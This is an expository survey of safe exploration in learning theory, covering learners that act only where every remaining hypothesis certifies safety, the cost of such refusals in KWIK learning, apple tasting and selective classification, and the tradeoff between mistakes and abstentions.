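# Safe exploration by refusal: learners that act only where they can certify safety, and what that costs

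## Why a learner would refuse, and how refusing can stop it learning

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn from its own actions without letting it do serious harm in the process. It arises mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for its actions, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. At first the agent doesn't know which actions earn reward, so it has to try them, which is called exploration. Dario Amodei and colleagues illustrated the danger in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with a cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

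Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that most algorithms with a proof of good performance essentially try every behavior. Nearly all of learning theory allows this by assuming that the learner can recover from any error. Some work assumes that rewards lie between fixed bounds, so one bad action can lose only a limited amount of reward. Other work assumes that the environment resets after each episode (one run of the task from start to finish), or that every situation can be reached from every other, so no action is a trap. Under these assumptions, an agent that does badly for its first thousand steps can make up the loss later, but a self-driving car that has killed someone cannot undo the death.

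One response is for the learner to refuse to act unless its evidence already shows that acting is safe. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe this as a move from optimism under uncertainty, which assumes untried actions are good until evidence shows otherwise, to pessimism, which prefers inaction when evidence is insufficient. Refusal prevents harm under stated assumptions, but it can also stop the learner from learning at all.

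### The basic terms

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) also uses the example of a cleaning robot, which must learn to vacuum a house without rolling off a staircase or over an electrical cord. A simplified version is enough to introduce the terms. The robot is in a hallway of ten floor tiles, numbered outward from its charging dock. A staircase may begin somewhere along the hallway. The tiles before it are safe, and the rest are unsafe. The owner has told the robot that tiles 1 to 3 are safe.

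An *input* is whatever the learner must decide about, here a tile. A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule about safety, such as "tiles 1 to 6 are safe and the rest are not", and the *hypothesis class* is the set of all the rules the learner considers possible. Here the class has eleven rules, since the last safe tile could be any from 1 to 10, or there may be no safe tile. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true rule is in the class. The *version space* is the set of hypotheses that agree with all the data so far. After the owner's remark, it contains eight rules, with the last safe tile anywhere from 3 to 10. The *region of disagreement* is the set of inputs that some of those rules label safe and others unsafe, here tiles 4 to 10.

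A learner *certifies* an input by showing that the input is safe under every possibility the learner has not yet ruled out. The robot can certify tiles 1 to 3. On the other tiles it *refuses*, or abstains, and a *fallback* takes over. A fallback is an action or policy known in advance to be safe, such as standing still. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each situation. A *safety classifier* is any rule, given or learned, that labels inputs or actions safe or unsafe. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which the learner acts. The robot's coverage is 30 percent if all ten tiles need cleaning equally often.

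*Sample complexity* is the number of examples or episodes a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. *Regret* is the total reward it loses compared with the best available choices. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. If it grows in proportion to $T$, the average loss stays above zero. Theorists usually study these quantities in one of two settings. In a *bandit* problem, the learner chooses repeatedly and sees only the reward of the action it took. In a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, each action also moves the learner to a new state, so a choice can affect which options are available later.

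### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Liaw and Plaut describe a harsher version in which one action has unboundedly good reward and the other unboundedly bad.

No algorithm can do well in both of two worlds that differ only in which action leads to Hell. Before its first move the agent has observed nothing, so it must choose the left-hand action with the same probability $p$ in both worlds. It therefore enters Hell with probability $p$ in one world and $1-p$ in the other, and at least one of these probabilities is a half or more. Adding a safe option to refuse does not solve this. An agent that always refuses avoids Hell but also never reaches Heaven, so its regret grows in every round.

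Every guarantee of safe and successful learning rests on some assumption that breaks the symmetry. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions in the literature into three groups. Either all errors are recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge (such as the exact safety rule or one safe policy), or it can get outside help. Real choices usually give the learner more information than the two doors do, because an untried action resembles some tried one. But using that resemblance requires assuming that similar inputs have similar consequences, which is false near the edge of a staircase, where a slightly longer step can cause a fall.

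### Why certified actions teach nothing about safety

Refusing can stop a learner from learning even when realizability holds and a safe fallback exists. Let $h^*$ be the true safety rule, and suppose the version space $V_t$ at step $t$ contains it. The learner sees an input $x_t$ and acts only if every $h$ in $V_t$ labels $x_t$ safe. If it acts, it gets a noise-free yes/no label, $y_t = h^*(x_t)$. If it refuses, it gets no label.

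Suppose it acts. Since $h^*$ is one of the hypotheses in $V_t$, and all of them labeled the input safe, the label must be "safe". Updating the version space means keeping the hypotheses that predicted the label correctly, and all of them did:

$$V_{t+1} = \{h \in V_t : h(x_t) = y_t\} = V_t.$$

If the learner instead refuses, it receives no label, so again $V_{t+1} = V_t$. The version space therefore never shrinks, and the set of inputs the learner can certify never grows.

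The robot in the hallway can vacuum tiles 1 to 3 a million times without ruling out any of the eight remaining safety rules. If the staircase begins at tile 9, the robot leaves five safe tiles dirty on every round. The argument concerns only the safety rule, so the robot may still learn a good deal about dust and battery life.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) contains a more general theorem, which also covers noisy numerical feedback. A set of safe actions cannot grow if every action outside it is unsafe under at least one function that matches the true constraint function on the set. Any algorithm that satisfies the constraint in every round with high probability then has regret of at least $T c^*$, where $c^*$ is the reward per round that it forgoes by staying inside the set. Richer feedback therefore helps only if it carries information about actions that the learner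 has not yet taken.

### When the label arrives

The derivation depends on the learner seeing a label when it acts and none when it refuses, and other feedback rules give different results. Under *full feedback*, the label arrives every round, as if a person walked the hallway each time and reported back. Under *refusal-only feedback*, the label arrives only when the learner declines to answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) uses this rule in its "I don't know" model. Such a learner gets labels exactly where its hypotheses disagree, so if the labels are noise-free, each refusal eliminates at least one hypothesis.

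Learning with feedback only when the learner acts is called *apple tasting*, a name from *Apple tasting* (2000) by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. The learner must taste or discard each apple as it arrives, and some are rotten. It makes a mistake by tasting a rotten apple or discarding a good one, but it never finds out whether a discarded apple was good. Raman, Subedi and colleagues give two everyday examples in *Apple Tasting* (2023). A spam filter gets no correction on mail it has hidden from the user, and a court that keeps someone in prison never learns whether that person would have reoffended.

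Helmbold and colleagues bounded the number of errors a learner makes with this one-sided feedback. They showed how to convert a deterministic learner that, under full feedback, makes at most $M_+$ wrong acceptances and $M_-$ wrong rejections into an apple-tasting learner that makes at most $M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$ expected errors in $T$ rounds. Raman and colleagues discuss two opposite cases that show how much more wrong rejections add to this bound than wrong acceptances. If all kinds of apple but one are good, the learner tastes everything until it meets the bad kind, and makes only one error. If only one kind is good, the learner must keep tasting apples that are probably rotten, because otherwise it could repeatedly discard the good kind without finding out. Under full feedback it would identify the good kind after one wrong rejection, but with apple-tasting feedback the bound is $2\sqrt{T}$,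 or 200 errors in 10,000 rounds. Raman and colleagues proved that when the true rule is in the class, the best achievable number of errors is always either constant, proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, or proportional to $T$, whereas the $\sqrt{T}$ case does not occur under full feedback.

All of these learners are allowed some mistakes and learn from them. So are the learners in recent work that may abstain and that see a label only when they make a prediction, a rule called *censored feedback*. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) extends its full-feedback results to censored feedback with slightly worse guarantees. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) shows that, against an adversary that does not react to the learner, censoring worsens the guarantees by constant factors plus a number of extra abstentions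 that grows only with a power of $\log T$. Its algorithm updates its version space only after mistakes, and every mistake follows a prediction, so the learner sees all the labels it needs. A learner that is forbidden to make mistakes, like the robot in the hallway, loses that source of information. Even in the easy case above, where one error is enough, that error might be a fall down the staircase.

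### Where the missing information can come from

The most direct remedy is to get labels for the inputs on which the learner refuses. Bennett and colleagues let their agent query a labeling oracle, such as the robot's owner, between episodes. In the hallway, either label for tile 7 would cut the eight remaining rules to four, and three well-chosen labels would find the true rule. But their agent may ask only about states it has already observed, so the robot first has to get within sight of tile 7 using moves it can certify.

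Paul Christiano's essay *learning with catastrophes* (2016) goes further and lets the oracle judge invented transcripts of observations and actions, so that training can begin before the agent has done anything. With unlimited questions, one could search every possible environment for a transcript in which the agent behaves catastrophically, train the agent against it, and repeat until none turned up. Christiano himself objects that the search takes exponential time and that a powerful system's catastrophic action might look inoffensive to a human judge. The scheme also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. One reader replied that this assumption fails if the oracle judges by outcomes alone and the environment can produce any outcome whatever the agent does.

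Graded measurements help in a different way, by giving information about neighboring inputs. Suppose the hallway slopes, the robot tips over beyond a tilt of 10 degrees, and the tilt changes by at most 2 degrees from one tile to the next. This limit on the rate of change is called a *Lipschitz constant*. A reading of 3 degrees on tile 3 then certifies tiles 4, 5 and 6, where the tilt can be at most 9. A fresh reading on tile 6 may certify more. A yes/no label on tile 3 would have certified nothing new. Bennett and colleagues draw the same contrast for a safety score that is linear in the input. Noisy measurements of the score leave only a narrow band around the safety boundary uncertain, while even noise-free yes/no labels leave everything between the known-safe and known-unsafe clusters uncertain. The certificate is valid only if the assumed limit holds, and a sudden drop violates it.

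Random yes/no labels can carry graded information if the probability of each answer depends on how safe the action is. In *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024), the labels come from a statistical model with an underlying linear safety score. The agent can estimate the score from many labels, and its proven safety margin may widen as data accumulates. The argument about certified actions therefore requires labels without noise.

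The learner can also ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Or it can start from a policy known to satisfy a safety limit by some margin, called the *slack*, and use up the slack on experiments.

Finally, the learner may be allowed some unsafe trials if the harm from each is limited. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, study a bandit with some unsafe actions and count how often the learner takes one. Their rule applies a sequential statistical test to each action and discards those that fail. It finds all the unsafe actions in a finite expected number of rounds, so the expected count of unsafe trials stops growing. However, the test sometimes discards a safe action, and a faster test does so more often. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) extends the result to MDPs with a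 yes/no damage signal. In its simulations, the agent with the safety test reached the goal in all 100 test runs, while a standard agent reached it in 49, whether trained for 20,000 episodes or 50,000. This approach works well for a robot that bumps into chair legs, but not for the stairs if the first fall destroys the robot.

### Safety as a constraint or as part of the reward

Liaw and Plaut divide theoretical work on safe exploration into two traditions. In the first, the agent maximizes reward subject to a separate limit on harm, as in a *constrained MDP*. In the second, reward is the only objective, and catastrophe is represented as a hugely negative reward or as a trap state that the agent cannot escape.

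The choice changes what a learner should do when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose a fall reduces reward by 1,000 units, crossing tile 4 carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fall, and cleaning the tile adds 0.01. The expected loss is 0.001, so a learner that counts falls as lost reward should cross, but a learner under the constraint "never fall" should refuse, however large the reward for cleaning the tile.

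The distinction matters less if one accepts an argument from AI alignment forums. In this argument, the whole history of training, across all episodes, is one long decision problem. If some outcomes are bad enough to dominate the total regret, an algorithm with low regret must avoid them while it gathers information that is useful later. On this view, safe exploration has the same goal as learning in general, and some reward distributions require caution.

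This definition seems largely right, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved. Heaven or Hell shows that a low-regret algorithm may not exist, and the argument does not supply the assumption that would make one possible. Somebody also has to assign a loss to the catastrophe, and any finite loss becomes negligible when averaged over a long enough run. If a fall counts as a loss of 10,000 units and the robot takes 100 million steps, one fall adds 0.0001 to the average regret per step. The definition of regret matters too. Some authors compare the agent with a reference policy only in the states the agent reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell succeeds by that measure, because no action available there is better than any other.

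Christiano's essay defines a catastrophe as an event that one is unwilling to let happen even once. It measures an algorithm's probability of catastrophic failure separately from its total reward if no such failure occurs, which avoids having to choose a numerical penalty for catastrophe.

### Never, almost never, and on average

Safety guarantees differ in strength, and papers can easily blur the differences by calling them all "safe". The strongest is that the learner is *never unsafe*. Bennett and colleagues prove that every action their algorithm takes during training is certain to be safe. Only their claim that the final policy earns nearly the best possible reward carries a chance of failure, $\delta$. For costs that add up over an episode, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar requirement, that the total stay under its limit with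 probability 1.

A weaker promise is that the learner is *unsafe with probability at most $\delta$*. How much weaker depends on what the probability covers. If $\delta$ is 1 percent for a lifetime of cleaning, the robot has at least a 99 percent chance of never falling. If it is 1 percent for each run, and runs are independent, the chance of getting through a thousand runs without a fall could be as low as about 1 in 23,000.

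The weakest guarantee is *safe on average*, meaning that expected cost stays below a limit. A robot that falls down the stairs on one run in a hundred satisfies a limit of 0.01 falls per run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint is of this kind and does not bound the cost of every individual run. Under its theorem, the limit on *average* cost holds in all training episodes at once with probability at least $1-2\delta$. A reader who saw only "safe with high probability" could mistake this for a much stronger result. *Safety by Design* (2026) instead limits the actual cost in a round, with $\delta$ as the tolerated chance of exceeding the threshold. In its model, a larger action raises both the average cost and the size of the fluctuations around it, and a limit on the average would not account for the fluctuations.

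Bennett and colleagues acknowledge a major limitation, which is that even this "never" is guaranteed only if the true safety rule is in the hypothesis class and the fallback is safe. If the hallway has a loose tile at number 2, which none of the eleven rules allows for, the robot will certify that tile as safe and drive across it.

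## Predicting only when every remaining hypothesis agrees

The hallway robot's rule, to act only where the action is safe under every remaining hypothesis, comes from the theory of prediction. There, the learner sees an input and either predicts its label or answers "I don't know", which counts as a refusal. Prediction leaves out movement and reward, so it is the simplest setting in which to count how many refusals a learner needs to guarantee no errors. That number can be small or grow without limit, depending mainly on the hypothesis class and on who chooses the inputs.

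Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, gave an early definition of such a learner. They started from Leslie Valiant's model of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which the learner receives random labeled examples and must output a rule that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, mislabels at most a share $\epsilon$ of new inputs from the same distribution. Nobody knows in advance which inputs it will mislabel. Rivest and Sloan instead asked for a program that can answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know", and called a learner *reliable* if its program never gives a wrong "Yes" or "No". Since a program that always answers "I don't know" is reliable, they also required the learner to be *probably almost always useful*, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$, its program answers "I don't know" on at most a share $\epsilon$ of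 inputs.

Their running example is the tax definition of a dependent, which combines income, age, kinship and financial support. A learner's training data may not include an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors are all dead. Such cases are so rare that a PAC learner may misclassify them, but a reliable learner has to output "I don't know".

In Rivest and Sloan's method, a teacher breaks the concept into small steps, such as "my child or my parent", and teaches one step per round. At each step the learner keeps every candidate formula that fits the examples, whereas an ordinary learner would pick one. It answers only if the candidates agree at every step. It rarely refuses if it has seen enough examples. Suppose there are $K$ candidates per step and $\ell$ steps. With enough examples, every surviving candidate is probably wrong on at most a share $\epsilon/(\ell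 K)$ of inputs. Candidates can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most $\epsilon/\ell$ of inputs at each step and $\epsilon$ overall. The number of examples needed grows slightly faster than $K$, but for a PAC learner it grows with $\log K$. The method is still practical because the steps are so simple that $K$ stays small.

### Inputs that an adversary may choose

Rivest and Sloan's guarantee of usefulness assumes that inputs arrive at random from one fixed distribution. An exploring agent violates this assumption because what it has learned affects where it goes next. Li and colleagues designed the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) model for this situation.

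In KWIK, the learner is given the hypothesis class $H$, an accuracy $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The environment picks the true function $h^*$ from $H$ and then presents inputs one at a time, in an order that may be adversarial. For each input, the learner either predicts a value or answers "I don't know", and it receives feedback only when it refuses to predict. The run fails if any prediction is more than $\epsilon$ from the true value, and the probability of failure must be at most $\delta$. The total number of refusals must stay within a bound $B(\epsilon,\delta)$ however long the run lasts.

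KWIK learning was originally meant to help agents explore boldly. In Li and colleagues' example, an agent repeatedly crosses a small network and wants the lowest-cost route. The top path costs 12 and the middle path 13, but the agent knows only some features of each edge and must learn how they determine its cost. If it tries the middle path first and fits a plausible formula to what it observes, the formula can predict a cost of 14 for the top path, and the agent then takes the middle path forever. A KWIK learner recognizes that its observations don't determine the cost of one edge on the top path. It provisionally assigns that edge zero cost, tries it, and finds the lower-cost route. This agent treats "I don't know" as a reason to try the edge, but a cautious agent can treat it as a reason to stay away, as in SABRE, the algorithm of Bennett and colleagues.

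### The enumeration algorithm

The most general KWIK algorithm for finite classes is *enumeration*, which requires noise-free labels. The learner starts with the version space $V = H$. If every hypothesis in $V$ gives an input $x$ the same label, the learner predicts that label. Otherwise it refuses, sees the true label $y$, and removes from $V$ every hypothesis that gave a different label.

The algorithm makes no mistakes. Because $h^*$ is in $H$ and always gives the true label, no observation can remove it from $V$. When all the hypotheses in $V$ agree, they agree with $h^*$, so the prediction is correct.

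It also refuses at most $|H|-1$ times. It refuses only when at least two hypotheses in $V$ disagree, and the label then removes at least one of them. After $|H|-1$ refusals, at most one hypothesis remains, so no further disagreement or refusal is possible.

Only the first argument assumes realizability, meaning that $h^*$ is in $H$. If $h^*$ is not in $H$, the limit on refusals still holds, as Li and colleagues require of every KWIK learner, but the learner's predictions may be wrong.

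Li and colleagues illustrate enumeration with a bar. One patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict whether there will be a fight based on who is present. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so enumeration refuses at most 89 times. A learner that memorized the outcome for each group might have to refuse 1,024 times.

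The number of refusals in a run depends on how evenly each label splits the version space. In the hallway, eight rules remained after the owner's remark, and labels for three well-chosen tiles could be enough to identify the true one. But a KWIK learner doesn't choose its inputs. If the staircase begins at tile 4 and the environment presents tile 10, then 9, and so on down to 4, each "unsafe" label removes only one rule, and the learner refuses seven times.

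### One exception among a million inputs

Enumeration can reach its worst case on a class that is trivial to learn when mistakes are allowed. Suppose each input is a string of $n$ bits, and exactly one of the $2^n$ strings is positive. The class, called *singletons*, has one hypothesis for each possible positive string. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, use it to show how many more don't-know predictions a learner may need when mistakes are banned.

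Suppose each hypothesis labels exactly one $n$-bit string positive, and one hypothesis is correct. A learner that is allowed mistakes can answer "negative" until the positive string arrives. It makes one mistake there and then knows the correct hypothesis. A learner that must never be wrong has to refuse on every new string while more than one hypothesis remains, because one of them labels that string positive and the others label it negative. Each "negative" label rules out only one hypothesis, so in the worst case the learner refuses on $2^n-1$ strings, or 1,048,575 for $n=20$, before it knows the correct one.

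More ordinary rules, such as conjunctions ("the patient has symptoms 2, 5 and 9"), have the same problem. Li and colleagues note that learning a conjunction over $n$ yes/no features takes at most $n+1$ mistakes but may take on the order of $2^{n/2}$ refusals. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes but potentially about a million refusals. Learning never requires more mistakes than refusals, because any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-making learner with the same bound if it guesses whenever it would have refused.

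A large class does not always require many refusals, however. In noiseless linear regression the true function is $h^*(x) = w\cdot x$ for an unknown vector $w$ of $n$ numbers. The class is infinite, so the bound $|H|-1$ is useless, but $n$ refusals are enough. Suppose the learner has seen the values at $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the next input is $x_1-x_2$. Its value must be $h^*(x_1)-h^*(x_2)$, whatever $w$ is. The learner can likewise predict on any input that is a linear combination of earlier ones. It refuses only when the new input is not such a combination, which can happen at most $n$ times in $n$ dimensions. Each value it sees determines $h^*$ on a whole line of inputs, unlike a "negative" label in the singleton class, which determines it on only one string.

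Noise reduces this advantage. To estimate the bias of a coin to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, Li and colleagues' method refuses 738 times, but it would need to refuse only once if it could observe the bias directly. For linear regression in $n$ dimensions with accuracy $\epsilon$, noisy values raise their bound on refusals from $n$ to roughly $n^3/\epsilon^4$. With $n = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound rises from ten to ten million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Part of the increase comes from allowing the inputs to depend on the learner's behavior. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) cites a bound of roughly $n/\epsilon^2$, or 1,000 in the same example, for an adversary that cannot adapt to the learner.

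### Fewer refusals in exchange for a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues asked how many refusals a learner needs if it may make up to $k$ mistakes. In their model the label arrives every round, so a learner that errs finds out. They proved that for any finite class the learner needs at most

$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

refusals. For a million hypotheses, one permitted mistake reduces the bound from 999,999 refusals to 2,000. Two mistakes reduce it to 300, and five to 60.

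The proof for $k=1$ replaces unanimity with a vote. On each input, the learner counts how many hypotheses in the version space give each label. If fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ are in the minority, it predicts the majority label, and otherwise it refuses. With a million hypotheses, the threshold is 1,000. Every refusal removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, whichever side turns out to be wrong, so there can be at most 1,000 refusals before the first mistake. A mistake means the minority was right, which leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses. The learner then switches to plain enumeration, refuses fewer than 1,000 more times, and makes no more mistakes.

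For larger $k$, the threshold starts at $|H|^{k/(k+1)}$, and the learner lowers it after each mistake. With $k=2$ and a million hypotheses, the threshold starts at 10,000, and the learner refuses at most 100 times before its first mistake. That mistake leaves at most 10,000 hypotheses, so the threshold drops to 100, allowing at most 100 more refusals before the second mistake. At most 100 hypotheses then remain, and the learner switches to enumeration, which adds at most 100 refusals, for a total of at most 300.

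Sayedi and colleagues point out the similarity to the egg-dropping puzzle, in which someone has two identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor of an $n$-story building from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg left, she must go up floor by floor, as in enumeration, but with two she can take larger steps at first. The best strategy needs about $\sqrt{2n}$ drops. Similarly adjusting the voting threshold after every input reduces the bound for $k=1$ from $2\sqrt{|H|}$ to $\sqrt{2|H|}$, or about 1,414 for a million hypotheses.

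These bounds depend only on the size of the class, so they can be far too high. For the 1,048,576 singletons on 20 bits, the formula allows 2,048 refusals with one mistake, but the true number of refusals is zero. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, defined a measure that gives the exact worst case for each class. It extends the *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that may not refuse.

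The extended version treats learning as a game with a mistake budget. Let $E(V,k)$ be the number of rounds with a refusal or a mistake that the adversary can force when the version space is $V$ and $k$ mistakes remain. If $V$ contains a single hypothesis, $E(V,k)=0$. Otherwise the adversary picks an input $x$ from the region of disagreement and a label $y$ that it will reveal if the learner refuses. The learner can refuse, which leaves the hypotheses $V_{x,y}$ that label $x$ as $y$ and keeps the budget at $k$. Or it can predict $y$, in which case the adversary reveals the opposite label $\bar y$ and the budget falls to $k-1$. The learner picks whichever is better for it, so for $k \geq 1$ and a finite class,

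$$E(V,k) = 1+\max_{x,\,y}\ \min\{E(V_{x,y},\,k),\ E(V_{x,\bar y},\,k-1)\}.$$

When the learner has no mistakes left, it can only refuse, so only the first term applies. For singletons with one mistake allowed, the learner predicts "negative". If the adversary makes that prediction wrong, only one hypothesis remains and the game ends, so $E=1$.

Zhang and Chaudhuri also used this measure to tighten the bound for classes of a given size. The new bound is the largest $t$ for which $\binom{t}{0}+\binom{t}{1}+\dots+\binom{t}{k+1}$ is at most $|H|$. No bound that depends only on size can be tighter, because thresholds on a line, the kind of rule in the hallway robot example, reach this one exactly. The numbers for a million hypotheses are as follows.

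| Mistakes allowed | Earlier bound on refusals | Zhang and Chaudhuri's bound on refusals plus mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 (enumeration) | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 (Sayedi and colleagues) | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 (Sayedi and colleagues) | 181 |
| 5 | 60 (Sayedi and colleagues) | 31 |

Whether to accept mistakes in exchange for fewer refusals depends on the consequences of a mistake. A spam filter should accept one error to avoid hundreds of thousands of refusals, but if the first mistake destroys the robot, only the top row is available. Allowing a few mistakes also doesn't always limit the number of refusals. Zhang and Chaudhuri consider an infinite set of inputs with up to $l$ exceptions. A learner that may make $l$ mistakes never needs to refuse, but if it may make only $l-1$, an adversary can force any number of refusals.

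### Random examples instead of hostile ones

Many of these refusals happen because an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose instead that inputs arrive at random from a continuous distribution and that the true rule is a threshold on a line, safe below it and unsafe above. After $m$ labels, the learner refuses only inputs between the highest one labeled safe and the lowest one labeled unsafe. On each side of the threshold, the nearest example is on average about $1/m$ of the distribution away, so the learner refuses roughly $2/m$ of inputs, or 0.2 percent after 1,000 labels. Over a million random inputs, it refuses at most about 27 times on average, compared with 999,999 times in the worst case for a million thresholds. This doesn't change if the learner sees labels only when it refuses, because it could already predict the labels it misses.

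El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the general version of this problem, which they call *perfect learning*. The learner receives $m$ random labeled examples and must have zero risk of error on the inputs it accepts. Their strategy accepts an input exactly when the whole version space agrees on it. They proved that no zero-error strategy can have higher coverage. If another strategy accepted an input on which two remaining hypotheses disagreed, its prediction would contradict at least one of them, and that hypothesis could be the true one.

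For a finite class, they showed that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the refused share is at most

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(|H|\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the refused share is 7 percent. An ordinary learner just picks a hypothesis that fits the data. The bound on its error has $\ln|H|$ in place of $|H|\ln 2$ and comes to 0.1 percent. Guaranteeing a refused share of at most 0.1 percent would take about 696,000 examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener used singletons to show that the refusal bound's linear dependence on $|H|$ is unavoidable in general, up to constant factors.

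For infinite hypothesis classes, coverage may be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example with linear classifiers in the plane, which label each point by the side of a line it falls on. All the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other, and the true line passes between them. After any finite number of examples, some line still separates a new point from the rest of its arc while classifying every earlier point correctly. The learner therefore refuses on practically every new input, although an ordinary learner would soon make almost no errors.

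El-Yaniv and Wiener also bound the refused share for linear classifiers. If the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds) in $d$ dimensions, the refused share shrinks at least as fast as $(\log m)^{d^2}/m$ for a fixed $\delta$. They consider this a strong indication that perfect learning could be useful in practice. But at a realistic sample size of a million examples, with all the other factors set to one, the bound is about 4 percent in two dimensions and over 100 percent in three, where it guarantees nothing.

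Other simple classes are also hard to learn under Rivest and Sloan's criterion. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, proved that no finite sample is enough for rectangles. The reason seems to be the same as for singletons. If every example so far is negative, a tiny rectangle around the next input would fit the data, so the learner cannot answer "No" to any new input. Kivinen also showed that for conjunctions of unnegated features, the number of examples must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of features. The number remains high even when the examples come from the uniform distribution, so the difficulty doesn't depend on a contrived choice of inputs.

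Random inputs make refusals rarer, but the answers are correct whatever the distribution. If a learner trains on one distribution and is tested on another, it may refuse far more often, but any label its hypotheses agree on is still correct. Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues extended reliable learning to shifted distributions and to inputs altered by an attacker in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*. In one version, an attacker may move an input by less than $\eta$, and the learner has to recover the label of the original. It can then answer only if its hypotheses agree on a single label throughout the ball of radius $\eta$ around the input it sees.

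A refusal also identifies an input whose label would be informative. In *active learning*, a learner sees a stream of unlabeled inputs and decides which labels to request. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, showed how to turn a good perfect selective classifier into an active learner that needs few labels. For linear classifiers on Gaussian mixtures, this reduced the number of labels exponentially.

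### The cost of checking for agreement

Even when few refusals are necessary, deciding when to refuse may take too long. Enumeration stores every surviving hypothesis, which Balsubramani notes can require exponential memory. With 100 features, there are $2^{100}$ possible rules of the form "at least one of these features is present", too many to list. The voting algorithm of Sayedi and colleagues has the same problem because it has to count hypotheses on every input.

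For some classes, the learner can check for agreement without listing the remaining hypotheses. In noiseless regression, it solves a system of linear equations. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner adds the new input to the training set, first with one label and then with the other instead, and tests each time whether a linear boundary can still separate the positives from the negatives. If it can in both cases, two surviving classifiers disagree and the learner refuses. Each test takes time polynomial in the number of examples and dimensions.

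Sayedi and colleagues also found a fast method for the "at least one of these features" rules. The learner keeps a pool of features that it doesn't yet know to be relevant or irrelevant. When the answer isn't already certain, it refuses if the input contains exactly one unknown feature, and the label then reveals whether that feature matters. If the input contains two or more, it predicts "positive". A mistake then shows that none of those features matters, which removes at least two from the pool. With $n$ features and $M$ mistakes, the learner refuses at most $n-2M$ times. Mistakes and refusals together never exceed $n$, the number of mistakes that the best method without refusals may make.

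### When the true rule may be missing

Some AI alignment researchers have proposed KWIK learning as a basis for reliable prediction. An AI system would answer a question only when its evidence settles it, and would pass every other question to people. The main objection is that the true hypothesis may not be among those the system considers. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem.

The bar example shows what can go wrong when none of the learner's hypotheses is true. Suppose Ann starts fights, Bob keeps the peace, and the learner considers all 90 pairs of instigator and peacemaker. On the first evening everyone but Bob comes and a fight breaks out, so Bob must be the peacemaker. On the second, only Ann and Cy come, and they fight. On the third, only Cy and Eve come, and the evening is quiet. The learner has refused to predict three times, and only the rule that names Ann and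 Bob is left. But suppose Dan also starts fights, which none of the 90 rules allows for. Whenever Dan comes without Ann or Bob, the learner wrongly predicts a quiet evening. It never refuses again, so if it sees labels only when it refuses, it never discovers the error.

A larger class that included pairs of instigators would let the learner handle Dan correctly, but the learner might have to refuse more often. What people would approve of is so complicated that any class sure to contain the truth would probably be enormous. The results on singletons and conjunctions suggest that a learner with such a class might hardly ever answer. A cleverer algorithm would not help, because El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no zero-error strategy can accept more inputs than the strategy of answering only when all remaining hypotheses agree.

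Theorists have therefore weakened either the assumption or the guarantee. Zhang and Chaudhuri assume that some hypothesis in the class is right except on at most $l$ inputs. A learner that must make fewer than $l$ mistakes may then have to refuse without limit, even if the class contains only one hypothesis, because any new input might be an exception. If the learner is allowed $l$ or more mistakes, the number of refusals is finite. For a million hypotheses, two exceptions and five permitted mistakes, their bound is about 516 refusals and mistakes, compared with 31 when there are no exceptions.

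El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* requires only that the learner match the best hypothesis in the class on the inputs it accepts. It shows that, under certain conditions, a learner can do this while refusing a smaller share of inputs as data accumulate, although the strategy is hard to compute. This is a much weaker safety guarantee, because if the best hypothesis labels the loose tile safe, a learner that matches it will drive across.

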